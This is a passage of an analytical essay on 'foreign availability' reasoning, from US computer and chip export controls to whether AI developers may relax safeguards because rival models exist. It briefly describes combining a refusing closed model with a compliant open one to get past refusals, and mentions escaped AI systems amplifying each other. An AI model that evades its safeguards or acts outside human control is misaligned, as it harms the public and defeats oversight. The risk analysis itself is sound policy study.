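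GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no empirical evidence or analysis to support this. The study assumed that a computer became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, because owners would replace it and the maker would lose track of the old machine. It said the cost of preventing leaks was no longer tolerable but did not estimate it. It suggested tracking might become difficult at anything from 200 units to several thousand. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the machines the study judged uncontrollable were more than twice that fast.

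GAO itself applied the legal description of foreign availability in a second report published the same day, also titled *Export Controls* (1998). It interviewed manufacturers and officials in Europe and Asia, and reviewed market and export data. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to follow US rules. The main foreign competitors were in Japan and Germany, which had similar controls. Only one German company reported sales of machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern. China, India and Russia could build only small numbers of less capable machines. China had announced a computer of 13,000 MTOPS, but US officials could not confirm it. GAO concluded that these countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction.

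American companies also told GAO that they had lost no sales in these countries to foreign competitors. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because by the time GAO asked, the companies could already sell most of these machines to civilian buyers without a licence, so foreign rivals had little chance to benefit from US controls.

Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated "Cold War concept" and that worldwide availability mattered more. The legal test counts only what a buyer can get from non-US sources, while Commerce's version also counted American computers already in circulation, including those that might leak through resale. An exporter's past sales could therefore become a reason to permit its future ones. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that the US helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

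Commerce had a reasonable argument about enforcement, however. Buyers could increasingly add processors to a computer after delivery, or link many ordinary machines together, and GAO agreed that this made control harder. But GAO said that any claim that computers were uncontrollable needed data, an estimate of the cost of enforcement, and a comparison with alternatives, such as modifying exported machines so that buyers could not upgrade them.

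Commerce issued 395 licences for these computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Exporters now had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was especially difficult in China. Unlicensed machines went to China and Russia, including 17 that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally.

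An Energy Department study finished in June 1998 concluded that China's nuclear weapons programme had the most to gain from such computers, particularly if a test ban came into force. Nobody had made that assessment before the 1996 decision. Congress had already tightened the rules by requiring exporters to notify Commerce before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The government then had ten days to object.

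The limits soon rose again. In July 1999 the administration announced it would nearly double the civilian limit for Russia and China, after pressure from the computer industry, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1999). In January 2002 President George W. Bush announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China, India and Russia. The new limit was 27 times the 1996 civilian limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis to justify the change.

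### Controls that stayed despite availability

Governments have also kept controls on goods they knew buyers could find elsewhere. In January 1989 Commerce reported to Congress that almost all the items it controlled for foreign policy reasons were widely available abroad, according to a follow-up note to GAO's *Export Controls* (1987). Commerce's report named the foreign sources and discussed what they implied for the controls. President Clinton's 1996 exemption likewise let controls on some encryption products continue whether or not comparable ones were sold abroad.

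Keeping such a control can be reasonable. In 1979 GAO gave the example of leg irons and shackles, which the US controlled to support its human rights policy. GAO accepted that the lost sales might be tolerable whether or not other countries sold the same goods. Even if the control did not stop the abuse, it could keep the US from taking part in it.

### Chinese etching tools in 2014 and 2015

The formal procedure was still in use in July 2014, when SEMI, a trade association for the semiconductor equipment industry, filed a claim about plasma dry etching tools, which carve circuit patterns into chips. SEMI said Chinese companies were making tools comparable to the controlled American ones, in quantities that made the control ineffective. The controlled tools could produce features of 65 nanometres or less, and chips made with such equipment had civilian and military uses, including in radar.

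Commerce opened the assessment in September with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), which asked the public for the names of Chinese models and manufacturers, production and sales figures, and any tests of imported tools. Officials then visited a Chinese producer of the equipment and a chip factory that was using a Chinese-made tool. These visits provided much stronger evidence than a catalogue because they showed that the product existed and was in use.

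The positive finding appeared in the Federal Register (2015) on 9 February, about five months after the assessment opened. The notice stated that all four criteria were met but gave no production figures or estimate of China's military needs, so outside readers could not check the finding on quantity.

The finding did not immediately end the control. The US had imposed it under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, and Commerce asked the State Department to propose that the group remove it. In May Commerce made the tools eligible for a licence exception for civilian buyers (Federal Register, 2015). This gave American companies easier access to part of the Chinese market while the tools stayed on the control list.

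### Whether the findings were accurate

GAO's 1988 audit examined how long the assessments took and what evidence Commerce used, but not whether Commerce's conclusions were correct. Checking them would have required knowing how many wafer saws or wire bonders the Soviet bloc could buy elsewhere, how well they worked, and how many its military needed. Commerce had struggled to establish these same facts. The number of positive findings does not show whether Commerce was right either, because exporters chose many of the cases and the government counted unresolved reviews as negative findings.

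The 1996 computer decision is a better check, because GAO later compared the claim of wide availability with the market and found little foreign supply. But that claim had not gone through the formal test. The case gives good reason to distrust untested availability claims, but it does not show how often Commerce's findings were wrong when it followed the full procedure.

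## Availability claims about AI chips and model weights

In 2025 US officials relied on availability when they decided which AI models and chips to control. Part 768 covers only national security controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, controlled both model weights and advanced chips for regional stability instead. Exporters therefore could not file a foreign availability claim for either, and officials did not have to show that a foreign product met Part 768's four criteria.

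### How the AI Diffusion rule treated weights

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It contained the first US export controls on AI models, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the recipient was from one of 18 friendly countries and territories. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations), a count BIS used as a rough measure of a model's ability.

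BIS set the limit there partly because smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers also supplied them. It argued that controls on these models "would be ineffective", and Congress had also used the word "ineffective" in the foreign availability test. BIS did not name the foreign models or compare them with American ones.

The rule also exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. US export rules generally do not cover published technology, but BIS also gave policy reasons. Independent researchers could study the safety of open-weight models, and small companies could build products on them, such as translation apps. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with 10^26 operations, and judged that the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. It concluded that the benefits of free publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

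Availability justifies only part of this exemption. A licence requirement achieves little for weights that anyone can already download, but a government could still try to stop a developer from publishing a new model. BIS left developers free to publish because it thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and that judgement could change as models improve.

### An exemption that moved by itself

BIS went further and exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight one. It reasoned that anyone who wanted a model for a harmful purpose would have no incentive to steal a closed one if they could download something better. To find out whether a closed model qualified, an exporter would:

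1. identify the most capable published model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks
2. estimate how many operations it would take to train a model that capable
3. check whether the closed model had used fewer operations than that

The limit was therefore 10^26 operations or the estimate from the second step, whichever was higher. If a developer published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. ArentFox Schiff said the limit could "float upwards" with published models.

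A related allowance for additional training would have risen too. Companies could keep their own modified versions of published models outside the control if the added training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the estimate from the second step, whichever was higher. In the same hypothetical case, the allowance would have been 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

This design avoided the delays of the foreign availability programme, which had taken 30 months to release the wafer saws fully. But it gave officials no chance to review a case and decide to keep the control, and it had no equivalent of the presidential override. To keep a control, BIS would have had to amend the regulation, and exporters might have shipped the weights before it did. An exporter could also classify its own model, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department,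 although it had a commercial interest in the result.

The published model could also come from anywhere, including the US, whereas under Part 768 only non-US sources count. An American company could have raised the limit for itself and its competitors by publishing a strong model. Commerce had similarly argued in 1998 that the worldwide availability of computers mattered more than their foreign availability.

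The comparison was flawed because it ranked the open-weight models by ability but judged the closed one by training operations. BIS acknowledged that closed developers had private methods that got more ability from the same computing power. In the invented case, a developer with such methods might use 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model better than any published one. That model would have been exempt even though nobody could get an equally capable one elsewhere.

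General benchmarks can also miss the ability that makes a model dangerous. A closed model might score below the best open-weight one overall but be much better at designing pathogens. Part 768 handles this better because it compares items on any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

None of this was tested in practice. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS believed that no existing model met the control's criteria, so at first there was nothing to control or exempt. The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. It promised a replacement but gave no timetable, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025).

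*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticised the rule for leaving most open model development uncontrolled. That is accurate, but the rule's weak point was that it left developers free to publish their models. Once a model is public, requiring a licence for a truly weaker closed model protects very little. The White House apparently left open-weight models out again in August 2026, when it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. It did not plan to publish the framework.

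### The dispute over Chinese chips

The chip dispute concerned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and its Chinese rival Huawei. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within earlier US limits on sales to China. President Trump banned H20 sales to China in 2025, then allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue, but China's President Xi showed no interest in buying the chip, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

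In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take a 25% surcharge (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell, remained banned.

The availability argument was that the ban no longer denied China much. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cited a person familiar with the White House discussions as saying that Trump saw less security risk in the sales because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Because the article did not name the source, it is hard to know what interest they had, but the account helped justify a decision Trump had just announced.

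Nvidia had the most obvious financial interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had urged the White House to relax the limits, according to Capacity's *Trump approves Nvidia’s H200 AI chip sales to China* (2025). Huang estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion. Nvidia publicly welcomed the decision as a chance for American companies to compete and support well-paid jobs. That argument is about the economic cost of the controls, not whether they worked.

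The claim of comparable performance concerned whole systems, not single chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, competes with Nvidia's GB200 system but has clear drawbacks in performance and efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) judged the H200 chip itself to be at least a generation ahead of China's best technology.

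Both descriptions can be true, because a company can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The extra electricity cost may deter a commercial buyer more than a military one. But China would then need more chips for the same computing power. If three Chinese chips did the work of one H200, to take an invented ratio, it would need three times as many.

Figures for how many Ascend 910C chips Huawei might make in 2026 differed widely in December 2025. Earlier reports had put its plans at 600,000, but US officials who reviewed the H200 decision concluded that it could make "a few million", according to Tom's Hardware, which took both figures from Bloomberg. Each CloudMatrix system uses 384 chips, so 600,000 would fill about 1,560 systems and three million would fill about 7,800.

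The officials who produced the higher figure were advising on whether to allow the sales, and the figure supported allowing them. It may still be right, but they published no evidence that would let outsiders check it. Both figures were also forecasts, which would not have been enough under the 1979 Act, and neither shows how many chips Huawei went on to make.

Even an accurate production figure would not have settled the matter without an estimate of China's needs. Nvidia's hopes of large sales are some evidence that Chinese companies wanted more or better chips than they could buy at home. They don't prove a shortage, because buyers with enough Huawei chips might still have switched to Nvidia's. But switching for that reason would mean the H200 was better, which weakens the claim of comparable quality.

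Within days, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Sacks had supported selling the chip to China and so had little reason to exaggerate the policy's failure, but he was relying on news reports.

Under Part 768, a country's lack of interest in Western products can count as evidence that it already has enough. That inference is weak for China's refusal of Nvidia's H200, because China was supporting its own chipmakers with incentives of up to $70 billion, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. A government that wants to build up a domestic industry may turn away foreign chips even when its companies are short of them.

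### The reasons the US government gave

Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with availability. Administration aides said the policy would keep American buyers about 18 months ahead and Chinese developers dependent on US technology, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg that the administration wanted American technology to dominate without compromising national security. Officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything to overwhelm Huawei.

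The 18-month lead is difficult to reconcile with the availability argument. If Huawei's systems matched Nvidia's GB200, which uses Blackwell chips, the continuing ban on Blackwell would not give American buyers much of a lead. Huawei might have matched the GB200 in one installation without being able to build enough systems, but then the supply would have failed the test of quantity.

The case for the H200 sales depended more on commercial strategy than on a demonstrated foreign supply. That strategy may have been sensible, since selling an older chip could take business from Huawei and leave it less money for research. But the sales would also give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime, and the reported evidence did not show that they could have got it elsewhere.

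### Copying weights and making chips

Factories have to make chips one at a time, so foreign supply can fall short of what a country wants. In the earlier machine tool example, American exports could still add 160 tools that foreign makers could not supply. Model weights are files that anyone can copy. Once they are public, foreign supply is sufficient because the country can make as many copies as it wants from one download.

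The Diffusion rule reflected this difference. For chips, it gave most countries an allowance of computing power for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 494,000 of the least powerful chips that the control covered. BIS would keep a running total of licensed exports until a country reached its allowance. Part 768 needs such a total but does not provide for one. Controlled weights had no allowance, and BIS planned to examine every application because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model.

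A copy of a model's weights is useful only to someone with the computing power to run it. If a model needs eight chips for each running copy, a group with eight chips can run one copy, while a state with 80,000 can run 10,000. The state can therefore do things with the same weights that the group cannot.

How much access to chips matters once a model's weights are public depends on the harm. Someone who needs help with one step in making a pathogen may need only one running copy, so the published weights may be enough. A state that wants to monitor millions of people or run thousands of cyberattacks at once needs many chips, so export controls on chips can still have an effect after the model is public.

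Running a single copy of a model at a given level of capability also takes less and less hardware. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year, according to an August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chip controls are therefore a poor long-term defence against individuals and small groups, even if they limit what a state can do.

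Chip exports can also affect which weights become available later. BIS wrote that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips. If American companies sold those chips abroad and a foreign developer used them to train a strong model and publish its weights, an exemption like the one in the Diffusion rule would release weaker American models from control. The US would have helped create the availability it cited as a reason to relax its controls. Its arms control agency warned of the same problem with computers in the 1990s. The process would also be hard to reverse, because governments can stop further chip sales and old chips eventually fail, but nobody can recall published weights.

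## Arguments for and against crediting what others have released

Crediting availability means treating a model as less risky, or relaxing its safeguards, because others already offer the capability. The reasoning resembles the original case for foreign availability in export control. It is most convincing for deliberate misuse, because an attacker refused by one model can use another. It is weaker for accidents and for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control. Another problem is that small risks from many developers can add up to a large one.

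### The case for crediting

In the earlier example, 100 groups attempt a harmful task, each with a 4% chance of success using the best downloadable model. A company then releases a closed model that is equally helpful for the task. If the company adds a filter that blocks every harmful request, all 100 groups use the downloadable model, and the expected number of successes is four, the same as without the filter.

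The filter burdens the company and its legitimate users either way. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the person who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, describes some of these burdens. To block help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic had to build filters into its live systems, keep them running cheaply, deal with complaints about false alarms and rule on customers' requests for exemptions. The drafter thought the result was a real achievement but was unsure whether it had been worth the effort. Staff who work on one safeguard have less time for others, so a filter that stops nobody can make people less safe if it delays an effective safeguard.

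Pausing development burdens a developer far more than running a filter does, and the argument about pausing is about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what all developers do and no single one can keep it low. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, this argument was the company's main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate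 protections in place in time.

A pause by one developer might be worthwhile if it persuaded others to stop, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives two reasons to doubt that it would. Some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. The evidence may also remain inconclusive for a long time, leaving a developer unable to show that its model is safe or to convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position might seem to be raising a false alarm. The policy's drafter accepts that pausing alone could one day be the best way to warn others, but opposes promising to do so in advance.

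A strict promise to pause can also distort the assessment meant to trigger it. The drafter felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked certain dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion would have forced a very damaging pause with little visible public benefit. A developer that may take its rivals into account can more easily admit that its own model is dangerous. This is a real advantage, but the argument comes from an employee of a company that benefits from the change.

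The argument against one developer pausing alone does not justify dropping a filter. A developer can keep up with its rivals while protecting its models better than they do, and the filter may reduce its lead very little.

Both arguments also treat the behaviour of other developers as fixed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk from building AI depends on how developers train and test their models and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, so it is unlike rolling dice with fixed odds. If so, the risk from rivals can change too, and a leading company's decisions might help change it.

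There is some recent evidence that a careful developer might not be alone. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slower pace of improvement in AI models in September 2026, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. But a company gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown until it delays a model, so this is weak evidence that the companies would slow down together.

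### When misuse risk stays the same

The filter example assumed that all 100 groups would find and use the downloadable model. According to Williams and colleagues, a developer can lower its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival without increasing misuse only if three conditions hold. Attackers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues judged the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

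Attackers may not know which model would help them most, and may use the best-known one. Suppose that only 60 of the 100 groups know what the downloadable model can do. Those 60 use it and have a 4% chance of success each. The other 40 use the closed model, whose filter leaves them with the 1% chance they would have had without AI. The expected number of successes is 2.4 from the first 60 groups and 0.4 from the rest, or 2.8 in total. If the company removes the filter, all 100 groups have a 4% chance and the expected total rises to 4, an increase of 1.2, even though every group could already have downloaded the other model.

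This condition is more likely to hold for a government or a well-funded group, which can test several models and choose the best. Export officials mostly worried about such buyers, but AI developers also have to think about individuals who act on impulse or have little technical knowledge. A company that wants to explain publicly why it has relaxed a safeguard also faces an awkward choice, because if it names the rival model, attackers learn where to find help.

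Williams and colleagues say that switching is probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one can be harder. The user may need suitable hardware and the skill to set the model up. Someone who already uses a closed model for ordinary work does not face these obstacles if that model stops refusing. The obstacles will not stop a determined attacker, and they shrink as people learn to run capable models on cheaper machines. They therefore provide some protection, but only temporarily, and a developer that relies on it should recheck it regularly.

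Using two models together can be much more effective than using either alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired strong closed models that refused harmful requests with weaker open ones that mostly complied. On one coding task, the most improved pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. The gain was much smaller for another open model, which succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 31% in its best pairing.

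The experiment used models from 2024, with one AI model writing the test questions and another judging the answers, so the exact figures are of little use now, but the general finding is more durable. A weak open model can make a new closed model more dangerous instead of redundant, which reverses the usual argument. If two models each give an attacker a 4% chance of success alone but 9% together, the second adds five percentage points, though comparing their separate scores would suggest that it adds nothing.

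However, the strong models in this experiment still had their safeguards. As Jones and colleagues point out, the result shows that releasing a well-protected model can add risk. A decision to credit a rival's model depends on how much more risk the developer would add by weakening those safeguards, which the experiment did not measure. If attackers can already get what they need through harmless-looking requests, the model's refusals may prevent little further harm.

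Even if all three conditions hold, the developer must still establish that the rival model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model is harder, because the rival may exaggerate its performance or keep some of its protections secret. Competitive pressure also encourages developers to overrate a rival's capability and underrate its safeguards, and either mistake leads them to relax their own protections too far.

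Crediting what others have released is easiest to defend when the alternative is a well-known, easy-to-run open-weight model that the developer has tested on the task in question. If that model is as helpful as the developer's own closed model, filtering the task on the closed model will stop few serious attackers. The filter may still be worth keeping if it imposes little burden, since it stops some careless attackers and can alert the developer to people attempting the task.

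### Accidents and loss of control

A rival's poor safety record does little to reduce the value of a company's protection against accidents. An attacker who gets a refusal may look for a model that will help, but someone in a mental health crisis who receives sensible advice from a chatbot is unlikely to go looking for worse advice.

The number of people harmed grows with the number of users. A rival's chatbot might have ten million users and seriously harm one in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. Another company might have 50 million users and safeguards that limit the rate to one in a million, or 50 people. If that company lowered its safeguards to the rival's standard, it would harm 500 people a year, and the total would rise from 150 to 600 even though the riskier chatbot was already available.

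A new model can reduce accidents by taking users from a more dangerous one. If all ten million of the rival's users moved to the safer chatbot in this example, the number of people harmed would fall from 150 to 60. But that benefit depends on the safeguards that crediting would remove. Williams and colleagues suggest that structural risks, which arise when AI changes the systems and incentives around it, may also grow as more companies deploy risky models.

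Each system adds its own risk of loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event and a second has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one does so is 1.99%, almost double. The second developer cannot argue that the first model is a substitute, because no attacker is choosing between them.

The two chances may not be independent, since developers train their models in similar ways. In the extreme case, a shared flaw means that either both models fail or neither does, and the chance of at least one failure stays at 1%. That is a more serious argument for a low marginal risk than availability is. However, a shared flaw can still make a failure worse, because both models would fail at once. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

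*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring the increase in risk mainly for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. Rogue AI is a new danger, so the risk without any AI is zero and the increase equals the total risk. The two differ only if the baseline includes other companies' AI systems, and then each company can treat part of a risk that the industry created as background risk.

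### Small increases on a moving baseline

Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 1%, and five developers each release a model that adds 10% to the risk left by the last. The risk rises as follows:

| Release | Risk after release | Increase over previous release | Increase over original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
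| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |

If five developers release models in turn, and each adds 10% to what was already available, the total increase is about 61%, because 1.1 to the fifth power is about 1.61. Each developer can still correctly report adding only 10%. If the limit were a 25% increase, no release would ever reach it on a moving baseline that includes earlier releases, but the third would exceed it on a fixed baseline.

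A developer could also stay under a moving limit by taking smaller steps. One model that raised the risk by 61% would exceed the 25% limit, but the company could reach the same level through five smaller releases. More companies would also raise the risk faster. If ten companies each added 1% a month, compounding in the same way, the risk would rise by about 10% a month and more than triple in a year.

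*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the general argument that, on a moving baseline, each new model can look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow, because by then most of the risk may come from models the developer does not control.

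The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep" and points out that one irresponsible company can move the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. Williams and colleagues describe the possible result as a race to the bottom, in which other companies lower their safeguards to stay competitive. Risk could rise much faster this way than through five increases of 10%, because one release would give every competitor the same excuse at the same time.

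A rule that allows every developer a 10% increase also allows larger absolute additions as the total risk grows. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the fifth adds almost 0.15.

The calculation shows what could happen and is not a forecast. Many releases may add almost nothing because they only match existing models. Better defences may also reduce the risk between releases, and a moving baseline should include them.

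The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed baselines leave out changes in the threat unrelated to AI, and that a company may be unable to keep to an old standard if its competitors do not. Fixed baselines are also a poor guide to what a single decision would achieve. In the example, the fifth developer measures a 61% increase against a fixed baseline, but blocking its model would still leave a 46% increase from the other four. A regulator needs the 61% figure to decide whether the total has become too high, and the 10% figure to estimate how much blocking the next release would help. A developer that publishes only the 10% figure omits the one needed to judge whether the industry as a whole has gone too far.

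No organisation has an agreed way to track the total risk across companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unresolved how to measure risk so that results can be compared between companies and also show how risk accumulates across all of them.

### A risk that several developers share

Critics and defenders of marginal risk have argued over an example with much larger numbers. Several developers are trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding. They are equally likely to get there first, and the first system decides what happens because, if it is safe, it prevents dangerous ones from appearing later. Each developer has only a 10% chance of making its system safe. The chance of disaster is therefore 90% of the chance that at least one developer succeeds:

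| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds so little risk because it changes the outcome only if the other two fail, which has a 4% chance. It could correctly say that its marginal risk is less than three percentage points. But all three developers are in the same position, so each can say the same. Their marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, while the total risk is 89.28 points, so more than 80 points are missing from the developers' figures.

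Marginal risk measures what would change if one developer withdrew and the others carried on, not how responsibility is divided among them. If all three withdrew, the whole risk would disappear, and dividing it equally would make each responsible for almost 30 points. The low marginal figure is a good reason to seek an agreement that covers all three, since one withdrawal achieves so little, but it only weakly supports each developer treating its own project as nearly harmless.

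One reply is that 2.88 points is an enormous risk in its own right, even if it looks small next to the other developers' contribution. In a world of about eight billion people, it amounts to an expected 230 million deaths.

Another reply is that the example leaves out how developers affect one another. A third competitor might make the other two hurry and spend less on safety, and each additional company makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach and easier to break. The third developer's real contribution could then be well above 2.88 points.

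Defenders of taking part can argue that a careful developer might lower the total risk. If the third developer had a 50% chance of making its system safe instead of 10%, its arrival would reduce the chance of disaster from 86.4% to about 76%. This is a stronger justification for building a dangerous technology than saying that the added risk is small or that others will build it anyway. But it works only if the newcomer is safer, so a company that relaxes its safeguards to match its rivals weakens its own case.

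Much of the result also depends on the very high probabilities. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the third would add 0.98 percentage points to the total risk, almost its full 1%. Overlap makes the marginal figure much smaller only when disaster is already likely. A company that believes the risk is low therefore cannot use overlap to dismiss its own share.

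People also disagree about what kind of coordination problem this is. If the danger were as great as in the example, each developer might prefer to stop as long as the others did. The problem would then be assuring one another that they had stopped, and reliable checks on one another's work could be enough. If some companies would rather continue even when everyone else had stopped, only outside enforcement would hold them back. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* rejects the idea that the industry faces an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Its argument is therefore mainly against relying on voluntary pauses and does not weaken the case for regulation.

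### Comparisons with liability law and transport

Courts have already faced defendants who each say the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If one mine had protected its workers, this worker would still have breathed asbestos at the other four and become ill. Each mine can therefore claim that its failure made no difference. Four of the five would have had to protect their workers to prevent the disease.

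Under the usual legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have occurred "but for" its conduct. When several mines contribute to the same harm to a worker, every mine might escape liability on that test. Some legal systems abandon the test in such cases and hold each party liable for failing to protect the worker. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies whose models contribute to a single injury, such as sexual images of a real person made without consent. A company that adopted a safeguard and then dropped it because of a competitor might be in a particularly weak position, since it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

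The comparison is limited because the worker breathed asbestos at all five mines, whereas an attacker may use only one company's model. A company whose model played no part in the attack has a much better defence than any of the mines. The asbestos case is closer to an attack that combines several models, or to a person who receives harmful advice from several chatbots. Still, the case shows that "it would have happened anyway" is not always an accepted excuse, even when it is true.

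Under the European GAMAB rule, a new transport system is judged against those already in use. This suits a new system that replaces an old one, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar comparison for AI systems that take over an existing process. But when a company releases another chatbot, its competitors' models remain available, so the rule is a weak precedent for crediting what others have released.

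The transport rule also differs in using the state of the art as its benchmark, so when somebody builds a safer railway system, the next one has to be at least as safe. An AI company that credits a rival's badly protected product uses that weaker product as its benchmark, and its standard can fall whenever somebody releases something worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

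Biosecurity research offers a closer precedent. If several laboratories already work with a virus, officials may consider the added risk from one more fairly low, while they are more likely to find work with a new pathogen unacceptable. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, so an outside authority can refuse the next application when the total risk becomes too high. AI companies that credit one another's models mostly decide for themselves whether the added risk is acceptable.

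## What company policies and laws credit

The most detailed rules in AI for crediting availability are in companies' own policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a rival's model affect decisions about their own under certain conditions. Other companies mention availability more briefly. European and Californian rules also give availability some weight, although California's statute disregards information available only from other AI models.

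### Anthropic's conditions for using the argument

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of catastrophe it covers, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the combined risk from everyone's models.

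Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. It must then report:

- what it knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how those comparisons affected its risk assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or developing more capable ones
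- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The last duty resembles the President's obligation, after overriding a finding of foreign availability, to negotiate with the countries supplying the item. Anthropic similarly has to show that it tried to change the conditions it cites as its excuse. But the President had to drop the export control if talks had not succeeded within 18 months, whereas Anthropic can keep using the argument however little its advocacy achieves.

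The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. The policy does not define a "major" role, so a marginal-risk argument that contributed to a decision without being decisive might need the four disclosures but not the extra approval.

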